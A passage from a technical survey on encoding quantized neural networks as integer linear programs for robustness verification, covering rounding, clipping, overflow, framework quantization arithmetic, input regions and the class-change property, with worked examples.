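An offset closer to 1 than necessary has no effect in exact arithmetic, but it leaves a smaller margin for the solver's numerical tolerance. If the quotient is exactly 13, the wrong value 12 violates its constraint by 1 − offset, which is 0.000015 at 8 bits. If every type has four fractional bits, every shift is by four places, so an offset of 0.9375 would suffice and would leave a margin of 0.0625. Mistry and colleagues expect no precision problems because B is small. At 16 bits, however, the margin would be about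 2·10^−10, which is smaller than the 10^−9 tolerance they give the solver for treating a value as an integer. The integer form needs no such constant, and the nearest wrong value always violates its constraint by a whole unit.

### Clipping and ReLU as maximum and minimum

The two rounding inequalities produce an integer that may be too large or too small for the output type. Mistry and colleagues clip it with

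q = min(ub, max(lb, γ))

where γ is the rounded value and lb and ub are the ends of the range. In a hidden layer, ReLU follows as z = max(0, q). The output layer stops at q.

Each maximum and minimum is a choice between two values, which binary variables can express. For z = max(x, lb), the paper uses two binaries, b_x and b_lb, with b_x + b_lb = 1, and five further constraints. The table lists what each constraint becomes under the two settings:

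| Constraint | b_x = 1, b_lb = 0 | b_x = 0, b_lb = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z ≥ lb | z ≥ lb | z ≥ lb |
| x − z ≤ M·b_lb | x ≤ z | switched off |
| x − z ≥ −M·b_lb | x ≥ z | switched off |
| z ≤ lb + M·b_x | switched off | z ≤ lb |
| x ≤ lb + M·b_x | switched off | x ≤ lb |

The first setting therefore means z = x with x ≥ lb, and the second means z = lb with x ≤ lb. With lb = 0 and x = −4, the first setting would require both z = −4 and z ≥ 0, so the solver must choose the second, which gives z = 0. With x = 3, the second setting would require 3 ≤ 0, so the solver must choose the first, which gives z = 3. If x = lb, both settings work and give the same z. The minimum works the same way with the signs reversed.

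A maximum is never smaller than either of its arguments, so x ≤ z holds in both settings, and *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* states it unconditionally. This leaves the integer solutions unchanged but tightens the relaxation. For example, with lb = 0, x = 10 and M = 1000, a fractional b_lb of 0.01 lets z drop to 0 in the version of Mistry and colleagues, while the unconditional constraint keeps z at 10 or more.

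Indicator constraints avoid M altogether. The paper writes the maximum with a single binary b:

- b equals 1 exactly when x > lb,
- if b = 0, then z = lb,
- if b = 1, then z = x.

In an indicator constraint, the value of b implies a linear constraint, but not the reverse, so the first line needs two of them: if b = 1, then x ≥ lb + 1, and if b = 0, then x ≤ lb. Because x is an integer, x ≥ lb + 1 is equivalent to x > lb. With lb = 0 and x = −4, setting b = 1 would require −4 ≥ 1, so b must be 0 and z is 0. With lb = 0 and x = 3, setting b = 0 would require 3 ≤ 0, so b must be 1 and z is 3.

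### How many variables a neuron needs

As written in the paper, the encoding gives each hidden neuron five numerical variables: the weighted sum, the rounded value, the inner maximum of the clipping formula, the clipped value and the output after ReLU. It also makes three choices, each between two values. The big-M form uses two binary variables per choice, for a total of 11 variables, and the indicator form uses one, for a total of 8. These totals do not depend on the precision.

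The totals that Mistry and colleagues report for their digit classifiers are nevertheless large:

| Layers | Connections | Neurons | Variables reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784, then two of 16, then 10 | 12,960 | 42 | 18,805 |
| 784, then ten of 10, then 10 | 8,840 | 110 | 15,229 |
| 784, then two of 256, then 10 | 268,800 | 522 | 278,485 |

All three totals equal the number of connections, plus eight per neuron, plus 5,509. The eight per neuron matches the indicator form. The 5,509 presumably comes from the input and output layers, whose sizes don't change.

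Most of the encoding's size comes from the connections between neurons, and little of it is necessary. The encoding gives every neuron its own aligned copy of each value from the previous layer. If all types are equal, as they are in these networks, each copy equals its original. Even with mixed types, the aligned value is the same for every neuron in a layer, so one copy of each value would be enough. This would reduce the number of copies in the largest network from 268,800 to 1,296.

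The number of binary variables is a better measure of how many choices the solver faces. In the indicator form, the largest network has 1,556 binary variables, three for each of the 512 hidden neurons and two for each of the 10 outputs. If every neuron had an 8-bit output that used its whole range, QVIP's encoding would have 522 × 256 = 133,632 binary variables before removing any.

One can go further. With a lower limit of 0, as in QVIP, the separate maximum for ReLU is superfluous. Rounding and clipping can also share their inequalities. For a neuron of the example network with integer sum s and output y between 0 and 63, let the binary a mean "clipped at the bottom" and c "clipped at the top":

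s − 16y ≥ −8 − M·a
s − 16y ≤ 7 + M·c
y ≤ 63·(1 − a)
y ≥ 63·c

With a = c = 0, the first two lines round s/16 to the nearest integer. With a = 1 and c = 0, the third line forces y = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 7, which holds exactly when s/16 rounds to 0 or less. With a = 0 and c = 1, the last line forces y = 63, and the first then requires s ≥ 1000, which holds exactly when s/16 rounds to 63 or more. Both a and c cannot be 1, because y would have to equal both 0 and 63. The encoding of the neuron has four inequalities, one integer variable and two binary variables.

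The first hidden neuron needs even less. Its output never exceeds 35, so the upper clip never applies, and its integer sum is at least −1260. What remains is

−8 − 1252·a ≤ 9x₁ − 20x₂ − 16y ≤ 7
0 ≤ y ≤ 35·(1 − a)

On the input (2, 4), the sum is −62. With a = 0, the output would have to be negative, so a = 1 and y = 0. On (10, 2), the sum is 50, and a = 1 would require 50 ≤ 7, so a = 0 and y = 3. This encoding uses one binary variable where QVIP uses 64, but it isn't necessarily faster to solve, because speed also depends on how tight the relaxation is.

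### The range of an 8-bit value

The encoding depends on the right values of lb and ub, but the paper gives two different ranges. Its general formula gives the usual signed range, −128 to 127 for 8 bits, which Zhang and colleagues and Alsmann and colleagues also use. But both worked examples clip 8-bit values to the range from −256 to 255, which takes 9 bits. The slides for the conference talk, *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized DNNs* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022), use the same limits for the type Q4.4, so this isn't a single misprint.

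In the two examples, no value leaves the smaller range, so the results are correct with either range. In a larger network, the choice of range could affect the results. If a neuron's rounded sum is 200, an 8-bit signed device outputs 127, while an encoding with the wider range passes 200 to the next layer. A proof would then apply to a different network from the deployed one. Anyone reusing the encoding should take the limits from the formula.

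### Overflow that wraps around

Some hardware wraps values around instead of clipping them. When a value is too large for its register, the register keeps only the lowest bits, so 128 becomes −128 in a signed 8-bit register. Mistry and colleagues model only clipping. They consider wrap-around difficult to express accurately in an MILP because MILP solvers have no built-in operation for it, whereas bit-vector SMT solvers do.

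But MILP solvers have no built-in rounding either, and the device that supplies rounding also supplies wrap-around. Introduce integer variables w and k with

value = w + 2^B·k
−2^(B−1) ≤ w ≤ 2^(B−1) − 1

The range for w contains 2^B consecutive integers, so exactly one of them differs from the value by a multiple of 2^B, and the register holds that integer. For the value 200 in 8 bits, k = 1 gives w = −56, while k = 0 would give 200, which is too large, and k = 2 would give −312, which is too small. Rounding and wrap-around both divide a number by a power of two, but rounding keeps the quotient and wrap-around keeps the remainder.

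Brinkmann and Drechsler used this construction to verify hardware designs. They show why it is needed with a circuit that adds two unsigned 2-bit numbers and checks whether the result is less than 3. For inputs 3 and 1, the real circuit computes 0 because 4 does not fit in two bits, so the check succeeds. Plain integer constraints make the sum 4, so the check fails. If the sum is also required to be at most 3, the constraints have no solution for this input. The correct encoding writes the result as i + j − 4σ, where i and j are the inputs and σ is 0 or 1, and requires it to be at most 3.

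A verifier that ignores wrap-around can produce a false proof. Vizel, Nadel and Malik, in *Solving Linear Arithmetic with SAT-based Model Checking*, give the example of two positive numbers with a negative sum. This is impossible with ordinary integers, but in signed 2-bit arithmetic 1 + 1 = −2, so the verifier would wrongly report that the sum can never be negative.

Wrap-around needs an extra integer variable wherever it can occur, but Brinkmann and Drechsler point out that a long sum needs only one. Intermediate wraps change the total only by multiples of 2^B, so the encoding can add everything exactly and wrap once at the end. If each addition had its own σ with the values 0 and 1, the number of combinations would double with every addition. A neuron with 784 inputs needs one k instead of 783 σ variables.

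Clipping can't be postponed to the end of a sum, as wrapping can. Consider 100 + 100 − 100 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. If the register wraps, 200 becomes −56, and subtracting 100 gives −156, which wraps to 100, the correct total. If the register clips after every step, 200 becomes 127, and subtracting 100 gives 27. An encoding of hardware that clips this way would need a separate clip for every addition whose result might leave the range. The general model of Alsmann and colleagues, which rounds and handles overflow after every operation, would need a similarly large encoding.

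The number of values k can take depends on the register's width. A sum over 784 inputs can reach 51 million, which fits in a signed 32-bit register, so k is always 0 and the encoding can omit it. In a signed 16-bit register, k could take any of 779 values.

The weak relaxation is a greater problem. If k may be fractional, then 200 = w + 256k has a solution for every w from −128 to 127, so the relaxation does not narrow the range of the register's content until the solver has branched on k. With clipping, a larger sum never gives a smaller output in the exact problem, and a relaxation can use some of that ordering. Large registers also cause numerical problems for floating-point solvers. With B = 32, an error of 10^−9 in k changes w by more than 4.

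The added work depends on the network, and tight ranges for the sums reduce it. If a sum is known to lie between 0 and 300, then k is 0 or 1 in the 8-bit case and two branches suffice. The method took about a hundredth of a second or less on every instance that Brinkmann and Drechsler reported, but their hardware designs were small arithmetic circuits, and their solver was based on exact elimination of integer variables.

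### Activation functions beyond ReLU

The max and min constraints cover any piecewise linear activation function. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, needs one additional rounding step. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, is a series of maxima. One of the collision avoidance networks that Mistry and colleagues verify contains a max pooling layer.

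Mistry and colleagues exclude sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent from their method because linear programming can handle only linear and piecewise linear functions. QVIP can encode a quantized sigmoid with its staircase constraints, which use up to 256 binary variables per 8-bit neuron.

*QNNVerifier* (2021), a tool built on a software model checker rather than linear programming, similarly replaces every nonlinear activation function with a look-up table. The table or the staircase must contain the values that the deployed device computes. If the device approximates the sigmoid with a polynomial or a coarser table, constraints based on correctly rounded values of the exact sigmoid would not match the device.

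## Encoding the scales and zero points of PyTorch and TensorFlow

The two 2022 encodings assume that a layer's integers represent multiples of a power of two, such as 1/16. PyTorch and TensorFlow allow the scale, which is the step between the real values of neighbouring integers, to be any positive real number. They also allow the zero point, which is the integer that represents the real number 0, to be any integer. EQV encodes this more general arithmetic.

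### Scale and zero point

Suppose a layer's outputs run from 0 to 4.1 and must fit in 8 unsigned bits. In fixed point, steps of 1/64 reach only 3.98, so the layer needs steps of 1/32 and uses only the integers from 0 to 131. A step of 4.1/255, about 0.016, would be about half as large and use all 256 integers.

Jacob and colleagues therefore map an integer q to a real number r by

r = s · (q − z)

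The scale s is the step between adjacent representable values, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. If the outputs run from −1 to 4.1, then with s = 0.02 and z = 50, the integer 0 stands for −1 and 255 stands for 4.1. The zero point must be an integer so that the format can represent 0 exactly, which matters because convolutions often pad the border of an image with zeros. Fixed point is the special case s = 2^−F and z = 0.

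Frameworks use restricted versions of this map, so an encoding of the general map covers the following cases. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* (LiteRT was formerly TensorFlow Lite) fixes the zero point of all weights at 0, keeps weights between −127 and 127, and allows a separate weight scale for each output channel. Layer inputs and outputs run from −128 to 127 and may have any zero point in that range. The inference library TensorRT typically uses only a scale, according to NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types*.

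### The weighted sum in integers

Take a neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and output y, all integers. Leaving out the bias for now, the real output should equal the sum of the real products:

s_y(y − z_y) = Σ s_w(wᵢ − z_w) · s_x(xᵢ − z_x)

Dividing by s_y and moving the zero point to the other side gives

y = z_y + M · Σ (wᵢ − z_w)(xᵢ − z_x), where M = s_w·s_x / s_y

The sum contains only integers, and the three scales combine into one constant multiplier, M. Jacob and colleagues found that M was always between 0 and 1 in practice.

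This form suits a linear encoding because the weights and zero points are constants. The sum equals Σ (wᵢ − z_w)xᵢ minus the constant z_x · Σ (wᵢ − z_w). Zero points therefore change some coefficients and constants but add no variables. Only M is new compared with fixed point, because it is no longer a power of two.

### The four steps of EQV's encoding

*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* computes a layer with ReLU in four steps:

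1. u = z_y + M · Σ (wᵢ − z_w)(xᵢ − z_x) + b
2. r = round(u)
3. c = clip(r, lb, ub)
4. y = max(c, z_y)

The last step is ReLU. Since z_y stands for 0, replacing negative real numbers with 0 means replacing integers below z_y with z_y.

The scaled sum u isn't an integer, but it needs no variable of its own. The encoding substitutes the first line for u in the two inequalities for rounding to the nearest integer:

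r − z_y − M · Σ (wᵢ − z_w)(xᵢ − z_x) − b ≤ 0.5

z_y + M · Σ (wᵢ − z_w)(xᵢ − z_x) + b − r ≤ 0.5 − ε

All remaining variables are integers, so the program is a pure ILP. Steps 3 and 4 use the big-M constraints for maximum and minimum from the previous section.

Here is a neuron with invented numbers. Its inputs have scale 0.03 and zero point 10, its weights have scale 0.005 and zero point 0, and its output has scale 0.05, zero point 20 and the range from 0 to 255. The multiplier is 0.005 · 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.003. The integer weights are 90 and −49, which stand for 0.45 and −0.245. The bias is 0.3, or 6 output steps. Then

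u = 20 + 0.003 · (90(x₁ − 10) − 49(x₂ − 10)) + 6 = 0.27x₁ − 0.147x₂ + 24.77

and the rounding constraints are

r − 0.27x₁ + 0.147x₂ − 24.77 ≤ 0.5

0.27x₁ − 0.147x₂ + 24.77 − r ≤ 0.5 − ε

For the input (113, 60), u = 46.46. With r = 46, the left sides are −0.46 and 0.46, so both constraints hold. With r = 47, the first left side is 0.54, so the first constraint fails. The clip and the maximum leave 46 unchanged. This value represents 26 · 0.05 = 1.30, while the real-valued neuron would compute 1.323.

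The constant ε has the same role as in QVIP. Here u is always a multiple of 0.001, so any ε up to 0.001 is safe. Setting ε = 0.01 would exclude the input (15, 43), for which u is 22.499. The paper notes that a suitable ε always exists because the sum before scaling is an integer, but its value depends on M and therefore on the layer.

### Folding layers together

Batch normalization shifts and rescales each output of a layer to aid training. After training, its parameters are constants, and it maps a value v to γ(v − μ)/σ + β, where σ includes the small constant that prevents division by zero. If v is a weighted sum with weights w and bias b, the result is also a weighted sum, with weights γw/σ and bias γ(b − μ)/σ + β. Frameworks therefore merge the two layers before deployment, and EQV encodes the merged layer.

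ReLU is also merged into the clip, as in QVIP, but the lower limit becomes z_y instead of 0. In the example neuron, this raises the lower limit from 0 to 20. ReLU6 also caps real values at 6, which would lower the upper limit to 20 + 6/0.05 = 140.

The savings follow from EQV's constraints. Rounding takes one integer variable and two constraints. Each maximum or minimum takes one integer variable, two binary variables and six constraints. If batch normalization ran as a separate layer, with its own rounding and clipping, each output value would need the numbers in the first row:

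| Per output value | Integer variables | Binary variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing merged | 7 | 10 | 34 |
| Batch normalization folded into the weights | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| ReLU also folded into the clip | 3 | 4 | 14 |

EQV's larger convolutional test network has 784 outputs in its convolutional layer, so folding batch normalization alone saves 3,136 binary variables and 10,976 constraints. In EQV's largest fully connected network, with 1,024 hidden neurons, folding ReLU saves 2,048 binary variables and 6,144 constraints.

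An encoder has to merge exactly the layers that the device merges, because each separate layer adds a rounding step. The order of merging and quantizing also matters. Jacob and colleagues fold batch normalization into the weights before quantizing them. For example, if a trained weight is 0.303 and batch normalization multiplies it by 1.5, the folded weight is 0.4545, which quantizes to 91 at a scale of 0.005. Quantizing first would give 61, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives 91.5, which isn't an integer.

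### What the deployed code computes

*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* states that its encoding is the first that "precisely captures" the quantization scheme of popular frameworks. This is correct for the formula with scales and zero points, but the formula leaves some details of the arithmetic open. The encoding multiplies by the exact M, rounds once, and rounds halves up, while the code that runs on devices handles these details differently.

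TensorFlow Lite avoids floating-point numbers at run time. Following Jacob and colleagues, it writes M as M₀/2^n with M₀ between 0.5 and 1, and stores M₀ as the integer nearest to 2^31 · M₀. For M = 0.003, M₀ is 0.768, n is 8, and the stored integer is 1,649,267,442. The device multiplies its 32-bit sum by this integer and shifts the product right by 31 + 8 = 39 bits.

The original code rounds twice, once after shifting by 31 bits and again after shifting by the remaining 8. Jacob and colleagues insist that ties in the second shift round away from zero. In their example, −12/2³ = −1.5 should become −2, but ARM's rounding shift instruction returns −1. In a reply in *Rounding differences between TF and gemmlowp* (Palangpour, 2017), Benoit Jacob wrote that rounding ties up had caused a significant loss of accuracy in whole networks.

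Google (2020) later described the treatment of ties as unimportant in practice in the source of ruy, a matrix library that TensorFlow Lite uses, and warned there that the code does not define the correct result bit for bit. Pinitas (2021), in *Simplify quantized multiplier*, then replaced ruy's two roundings with a single one that rounds ties upward. Both methods are still in use. A user's test of TensorFlow 2.21.0, posted as *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter*, found that the reference code rounds once in fully connected and ordinary convolutional layers, but twice in depthwise convolutions (which filter each channel separately) and in additions, subtractions and multiplications of two arrays.

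PyTorch once used integer arithmetic for this step on mobile processors as well, but PyTorch's *Enable float only requantization. Part 1* replaced it for convolutional and linear layers. The newer code converts the 32-bit sum to 32-bit floating point, multiplies it by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer with ties to even, adds the zero point and clips the result.

These differences change the output of the example neuron. The table gives its output before ReLU on three inputs. "Scaled sum" is the exact value of M times the sum including the bias, before the zero point is added. TensorFlow Lite would store every output 128 lower, but this makes no difference here because its zero point is also 128 lower.

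| Input | Sum with bias | Scaled sum | EQV | TensorFlow Lite, one rounding | TensorFlow Lite, two roundings | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 43) | 833 | 2.499 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| (48, 90) | 1,500 | 4.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| (4, 50) | −500 | −1.5 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

In the first row, 833 · 0.768 = 639.744 first rounds to 640, and 640/256 = 2.5 then rounds to 3. Rounding only once, after the division, gives 2, because 639.744/256 = 2.499. In the second row, PyTorch rounds the tie at 4.5 to the even number 4.

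In the third row, the version with one rounding gives a different answer from EQV, even though both round ties up. The stored multiplier is slightly larger than 0.003, because 2^31 · 0.768 ends in .664 and the conversion rounds it up. The device therefore computes a value about 3 · 10^−10 below −1.5 and rounds it to −2. If the conversion had rounded the multiplier down, the result would have been −1. So the documented rule for ties doesn't determine how the device rounds them. Using the stored multiplier in EQV's inequalities wouldn't help much, because a gap of 3 · 10^−10 is smaller than the usual tolerances of floating-point solvers.

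ReLU removes the disagreement in the third row because it maps both 18 and 19 to 20. The disagreements in the first two rows remain, and such errors occur in practice. In *Issue Replicating TF-Lite Conv2D Quantized Inference Output*, a user who re-implemented a quantized image classifier reports that about 1% of the values in many convolutional layers were off by one. A respondent attributes this to whether the implementation rounds once or twice.

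EQV's formula adds the zero point before rounding, while PyTorch and TensorFlow Lite add it afterwards. The order makes no difference if halves are rounded up, but it does if ties are rounded to the nearest even number and the zero point is odd. With a zero point of 21, for example, PyTorch rounds 4.5 to 4 and then adds 21 to get 25, whereas adding 21 first gives 25.5, which rounds to 26. An encoding adapted to PyTorch's tie rule must therefore also add the zero point after rounding.

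The published formula also differs from the device in how it handles the bias. The formula adds a quantized bias after the scaling, in output steps. Jacob and colleagues store the bias as a 32-bit integer in the much finer units of the sum and add it before the scaling. A bias of 0.3 is a whole number in both units, but a bias of 0.32 is 6.4 output steps, which the formula rounds to 6, or about 2,133 units of the sum. On the input (113, 60), the formula gives 46, while the device computes 0.003 · (6,820 + 2,133) = 26.859 and outputs 47. This is easy to fix by adding the integer bias to the sum in the constraints.

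EQV therefore models the published scheme much more closely than its predecessors, but it does not match either framework's outputs to the last bit. The difference hardly matters for average accuracy, but it can matter for a robustness proof, which must hold for every input.

### When the sum itself is not exact

So far we have treated the sum as an exact integer. Frameworks store it in 32 bits, which is usually enough. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) shows that two ways of adding products of 8-bit integers on ARM processors both give the exact sum for up to 131,072 products, if weights stay between −127 and 127. The largest layers tested in the paper have 2,048 channels. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so the way a processor divides up the work doesn't change the sum.

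They also tested this on two image classifiers running under TensorFlow Lite on two ARM processors, one with a special instruction for 8-bit products and one without. All outputs for 500 images matched byte for byte, as did every intermediate array for the 50 images they examined in full.

On older x86 processors, the PMADDUBSW instruction adds two products of 8-bit numbers and clips the result to a signed 16-bit value before it is added to the 32-bit sum. For example, 200 · 90 + 210 · 90 should be 36,900, but the instruction returns 32,767. With a multiplier of 0.003, the missing 4,133 amount to about 12 output steps. The result also depends on which products the code pairs. Newer x86 processors with the VNNI extension add directly into 32 bits. For processors without VNNI, the documentation for ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running trained networks, recommends a reduced number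 range that avoids the clipping.

An encoding of such a processor would need a separate clip for every pair of products, nearly 400 for a neuron with 784 inputs. Showing that no pair can overflow takes far less work. If the inputs use only 7 bits, two products add up to at most 2 · 127 · 128 = 32,512 in absolute value, so no pair overflows and the sum is exact.

PyTorch converts a neuron's integer sum to a 32-bit floating-point number before scaling it. This format represents every integer only up to 2^24, about 16.8 million. A neuron with 784 inputs can in principle produce a larger sum, which the conversion would round.

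### What a proof must copy from the device

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network from the deployed one, which also depends on the order of operations, the number format and the rounding of its environment. When integer sums are exact, their order doesn't matter, but the other factors still vary. Shin (2026) measured this variation in *Is INT8 Portable?* by running one quantized image classifier with identical scales on several processors. Two processors that shared the same integer code agreed on all 1,000 test images, while pairs with different code agreed on 958 to 965. These differences barely affected accuracy, since about as many predictions became right as became wrong. In every pair tested, the floating-point version of the network gave the same predictions on all 1,000 images.

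Roughly 4% of predictions changing is a lot for a verifier, because a robustness proof for one of these processors would not guarantee robustness on another.

Power-of-two scales turn the multiplication into a plain shift, as in the 2022 encodings. But when Shin forced all scales in the file to powers of two, the number of images on which an x86 and an ARM processor agreed fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded. Shin attributes the drop to coarser scales amplifying differences in requantization, and a separate check found no increase in near-ties. Another possible cause is that the two machines started from different sums, since the x86 processor in this pair lacks VNNI. In either case, a network with power-of-two scales matches a fixed-point encoding only if the code that runs the network uses the same arithmetic as the encoding.

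Some devices ignore the scales in the file. On a Qualcomm accelerator, Shin's network compiled and ran without an error, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% because the device had discarded the supplied scales. A proof based on that file would not have applied to the network running on the device. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra had a milder problem when ONNX Runtime accepted their request for one set of ARM routines but used another without warning.

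To make a proof carry over, an encoder therefore has to take the following from the device and the software that actually runs on it:

- the integer weights, biases and zero points after all merging of layers,
- the multiplier as stored, whether as an integer with a shift or as a floating-point number,
- the number of roundings and the treatment of ties, for each type of layer,
- the point at which the bias and the zero point enter,
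- the clipping limits, and
- the width of the sum, including any narrower intermediate results.

Copying the multiplier and the tie rule into inequalities is awkward, as the gap of 3 · 10^−10 showed, but QVIP's staircase can avoid this. In all the versions of the code described here, a larger sum never gives a smaller output, so requantization is a step function of an integer, whatever its rounding rule. One can run the device's own code to find the smallest sum that produces each output value and use these integers as the boundaries of the steps. In the example neuron, the output 24 covers the sums from 1,167 to 1,500 under PyTorch, but 1,167 to 1,499 under TensorFlow Lite. Neighbouring sums differ by at least 1, so the encoding doesn't need a carefully chosen ε. Finding all 255 boundaries by binary search takes about 8,000 runs of a short function. However, this encoding needs one binary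 variable for each output value the neuron can reach, which EQV's encoding was designed to avoid.

Encodings of the arithmetic do not cover hardware faults. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap on Embedded Systems*, point out that radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in an embedded device and invalidate a guarantee established on a development machine. They propose hardware that computes the most significant digits first and keeps three copies of them, but this hardware is still in development.

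## Encoding the input region and the property to be proved

The constraints so far reproduce the network's arithmetic for every possible input. Verification also needs constraints that restrict the inputs to the region being checked and constraints that describe a violation of the property. Both sets are small compared with the encoding of the network, but a mistake in either can produce a false proof.

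### Inputs within a radius

Zhang and colleagues give constraints for four ways of measuring the distance between an input x and the original input u. Let lb and ub be the smallest and largest values the input format allows, which are 0 and 63 in the example network.

The maximum norm limits the change to each input value separately. For every i, the region is

max(uᵢ − r, lb) ≤ xᵢ ≤ min(uᵢ + r, ub)

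These constraints only bound existing variables. For radius 4 around (10, 2), the bounds are 6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 14 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6.

The sum norm limits the total of all changes. An absolute value is not linear, so each input gets an auxiliary variable dᵢ:

−dᵢ ≤ xᵢ − uᵢ ≤ dᵢ

d₁ + … + dₙ ≤ r

The first line makes dᵢ at least as large as the change in xᵢ. The solver may choose a larger dᵢ, but the true changes still add up to at most r. For an image of 784 pixels, this encoding adds 784 variables and 1,569 inequalities.

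The third measure counts the changed inputs. At most r of them may change, each by any amount, which could model a few faulty pixels. Zhang and colleagues use their staircase constraints with three steps per input: the value is 1 below uᵢ, 0 at uᵢ and 1 above it. The published definition ends the last step just before ub, so an input that started lower can never reach the highest value. A counterexample with such a pixel at full brightness would go unnoticed. Ending the step at ub + 1 repairs this. A simpler encoding needs just one binary variable dᵢ per input:

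uᵢ − (uᵢ − lb)·dᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ + (ub − uᵢ)·dᵢ

d₁ + … + dₙ ≤ r

If dᵢ = 0, both ends equal uᵢ. If dᵢ = 1, xᵢ may take any value in the format.

The Euclidean norm requires (x₁ − u₁)² + … + (xₙ − uₙ)² ≤ r². The direct formulation needs these squares because linear constraints can't produce the curved boundary of a ball, so the problem is no longer an ILP. Gurobi accepts such quadratic constraints. Zhang and colleagues note that bitwise computations could make them linear, though not trivially.

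Since the inputs are integers, straight lines can do the job too. Let k = xᵢ − uᵢ, give each input a variable sᵢ for its square, and require

sᵢ ≥ (2j + 1)·k − j(j + 1) for every integer j from −r to r − 1

Each of these lines meets the parabola k² at k = j and k = j + 1 and lies below it at all other integers. Together they force sᵢ to be at least k² whenever k is an integer between −r and r, and to exceed r² for any larger change. The last constraint is s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ r². For r = 2 the lines are −3k − 2, −k, k and 3k − 2, and at k = 2 the last one equals 4, which is k². This encoding needs 2r inequalities per input, or 15,680 for 784 pixels at radius 10, so the quadratic constraint may still be the better choice.

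The four regions differ a lot in size, even with two inputs:

| Measure of distance | Inputs within radius 1 of (10, 2) | Inputs within radius 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 9 | 63 |
| Sum norm | 5 | 37 |
| Euclidean norm | 5 | 43 |
| Number of changed inputs | 127 | 4,096 (all) |

The paper also has an error in the Euclidean case. Before calling the solver, QVIP computes a range for each input, which the paper gives as uᵢ plus or minus the square root of r, rounded down. It should be uᵢ plus or minus r. At radius 4, the published formula would restrict x₁ to the values from 8 to 12 and exclude the input (14, 2), which is exactly 4 away. The error probably did not affect the experiments, which appear to use the maximum norm throughout.

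### "The predicted class changes"

Let g be the class that the network predicts for the original input. The class changes if some other output beats output g. Because the lower position wins a tie, a class before g needs only an equal score, while a class after g needs at least one more. Each class i other than g gets a binary variable vᵢ, and the constraints are

yᵢ ≥ y_g − M·(1 − vᵢ) for i < g

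yᵢ ≥ y_g + 1 − M·(1 − vᵢ) for i > g

the sum of all vᵢ ≥ 1

The last line forces at least one vᵢ to be 1, and the output for class i must then exceed the output for class g. With ten classes, the encoding needs nine binary variables and ten inequalities. For outputs between 0 and 63, M = 64 is enough.

Zhang and colleagues also encode the reverse, that vᵢ = 0 only if class i does not beat g. This isn't needed to find a counterexample, and the published version has an error. For i > g, it requires yᵢ < y_g when vᵢ = 0, but class i also fails to beat g when the two tie. Suppose g = 2 and an input gives the outputs (11, 10, 10). Class 1 wins, so this input is a counterexample. But class 3 ties with class 2, so v₃ = 0 would require 10 < 10 and v₃ = 1 would require 10 ≥ 11. Neither holds, so the solver cannot find this input. Replacing "<" with "≤" or omitting the reverse constraints fixes the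 error. The paper's constraints for networks that are not classifiers, where any change in any output counts as a failure, need the same correction.

Another option is to drop the binary variables and maximize the difference yᵢ − y_g. This gives a single linear objective when there are two classes, but with more classes the objective is the largest of several differences, which is not linear, so one has to solve a separate problem for each rival class or find a substitute. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, propose a new way to get a linear objective for several classes in single-bit networks. Using this objective and extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, they verified networks against larger perturbations than earlier integer programs could within a limited time.

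### The counterexample at (9, 3)

For the example network at (10, 2), the predicted class is 2 and the only rival is class 1, so v₁ must be 1. The class-change constraints shrink to y₁ ≥ y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs. With radius 1 in the maximum norm, the solver has to satisfy

9 ≤ x₁ ≤ 11

1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3

y₁ ≥ y₂

together with the constraints for the four neurons. One solution is the input (9, 3):

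- The first hidden neuron computes (9·9 − 20·3)/16 = 21/16 = 1.3125, which rounds to 1.
- The second computes (24·9 + 17·3)/16 = 267/16 = 16.6875, which rounds to 17.
- The first output is (−12·1 + 10·17)/16 = 158/16 = 9.875, which rounds to 10.
- The second output is (13·1 + 7·17)/16 = 132/16 = 8.25, which rounds to 8.

The class therefore flips from 2 to 1. The inputs (10, 3) and (11, 3) also satisfy all the constraints, and the solver may return any of the three.

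Here a wrong tie rule would not affect the result, because (9, 3) and (11, 3) are clear wins for class 1. It would matter under the sum norm, where the only input within a total change of 1 that changes the class is (10, 3), with the outputs (10, 10). An encoding that required y₁ ≥ y₂ + 1 would have no solution, and the solver would wrongly report a proof of robustness.

### The maximum robustness radius

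A yes-or-no answer at one radius gives little information about how robust a network is. The maximum robustness radius, which is the largest safe radius, is more informative, and one can average it over many inputs to compare networks.

QVIP optimizes the radius by solving a series of ordinary robustness problems, each with a fixed radius. This works because the regions are nested, so a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger one. Zhang and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of making the radius a variable for the solver to optimize, but found it practical only for small networks.

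The search first tests radius 1 and returns 0 if the network fails. Otherwise it tests a starting radius chosen by the user, and increases it by a fixed step until it reaches a radius at which the network is not robust. It then repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining gap. With a starting radius of 10, an image whose true value is 5 takes five tests:

| Radius tested | Result | What remains possible |
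|---|---|---|
| 1 | robust | 1 or more |
| 10 | not robust | 1 to 9 |
| 5 | robust | 5 to 9 |
| 7 | not robust | 5 or 6 |
| 6 | not robust | 5 |

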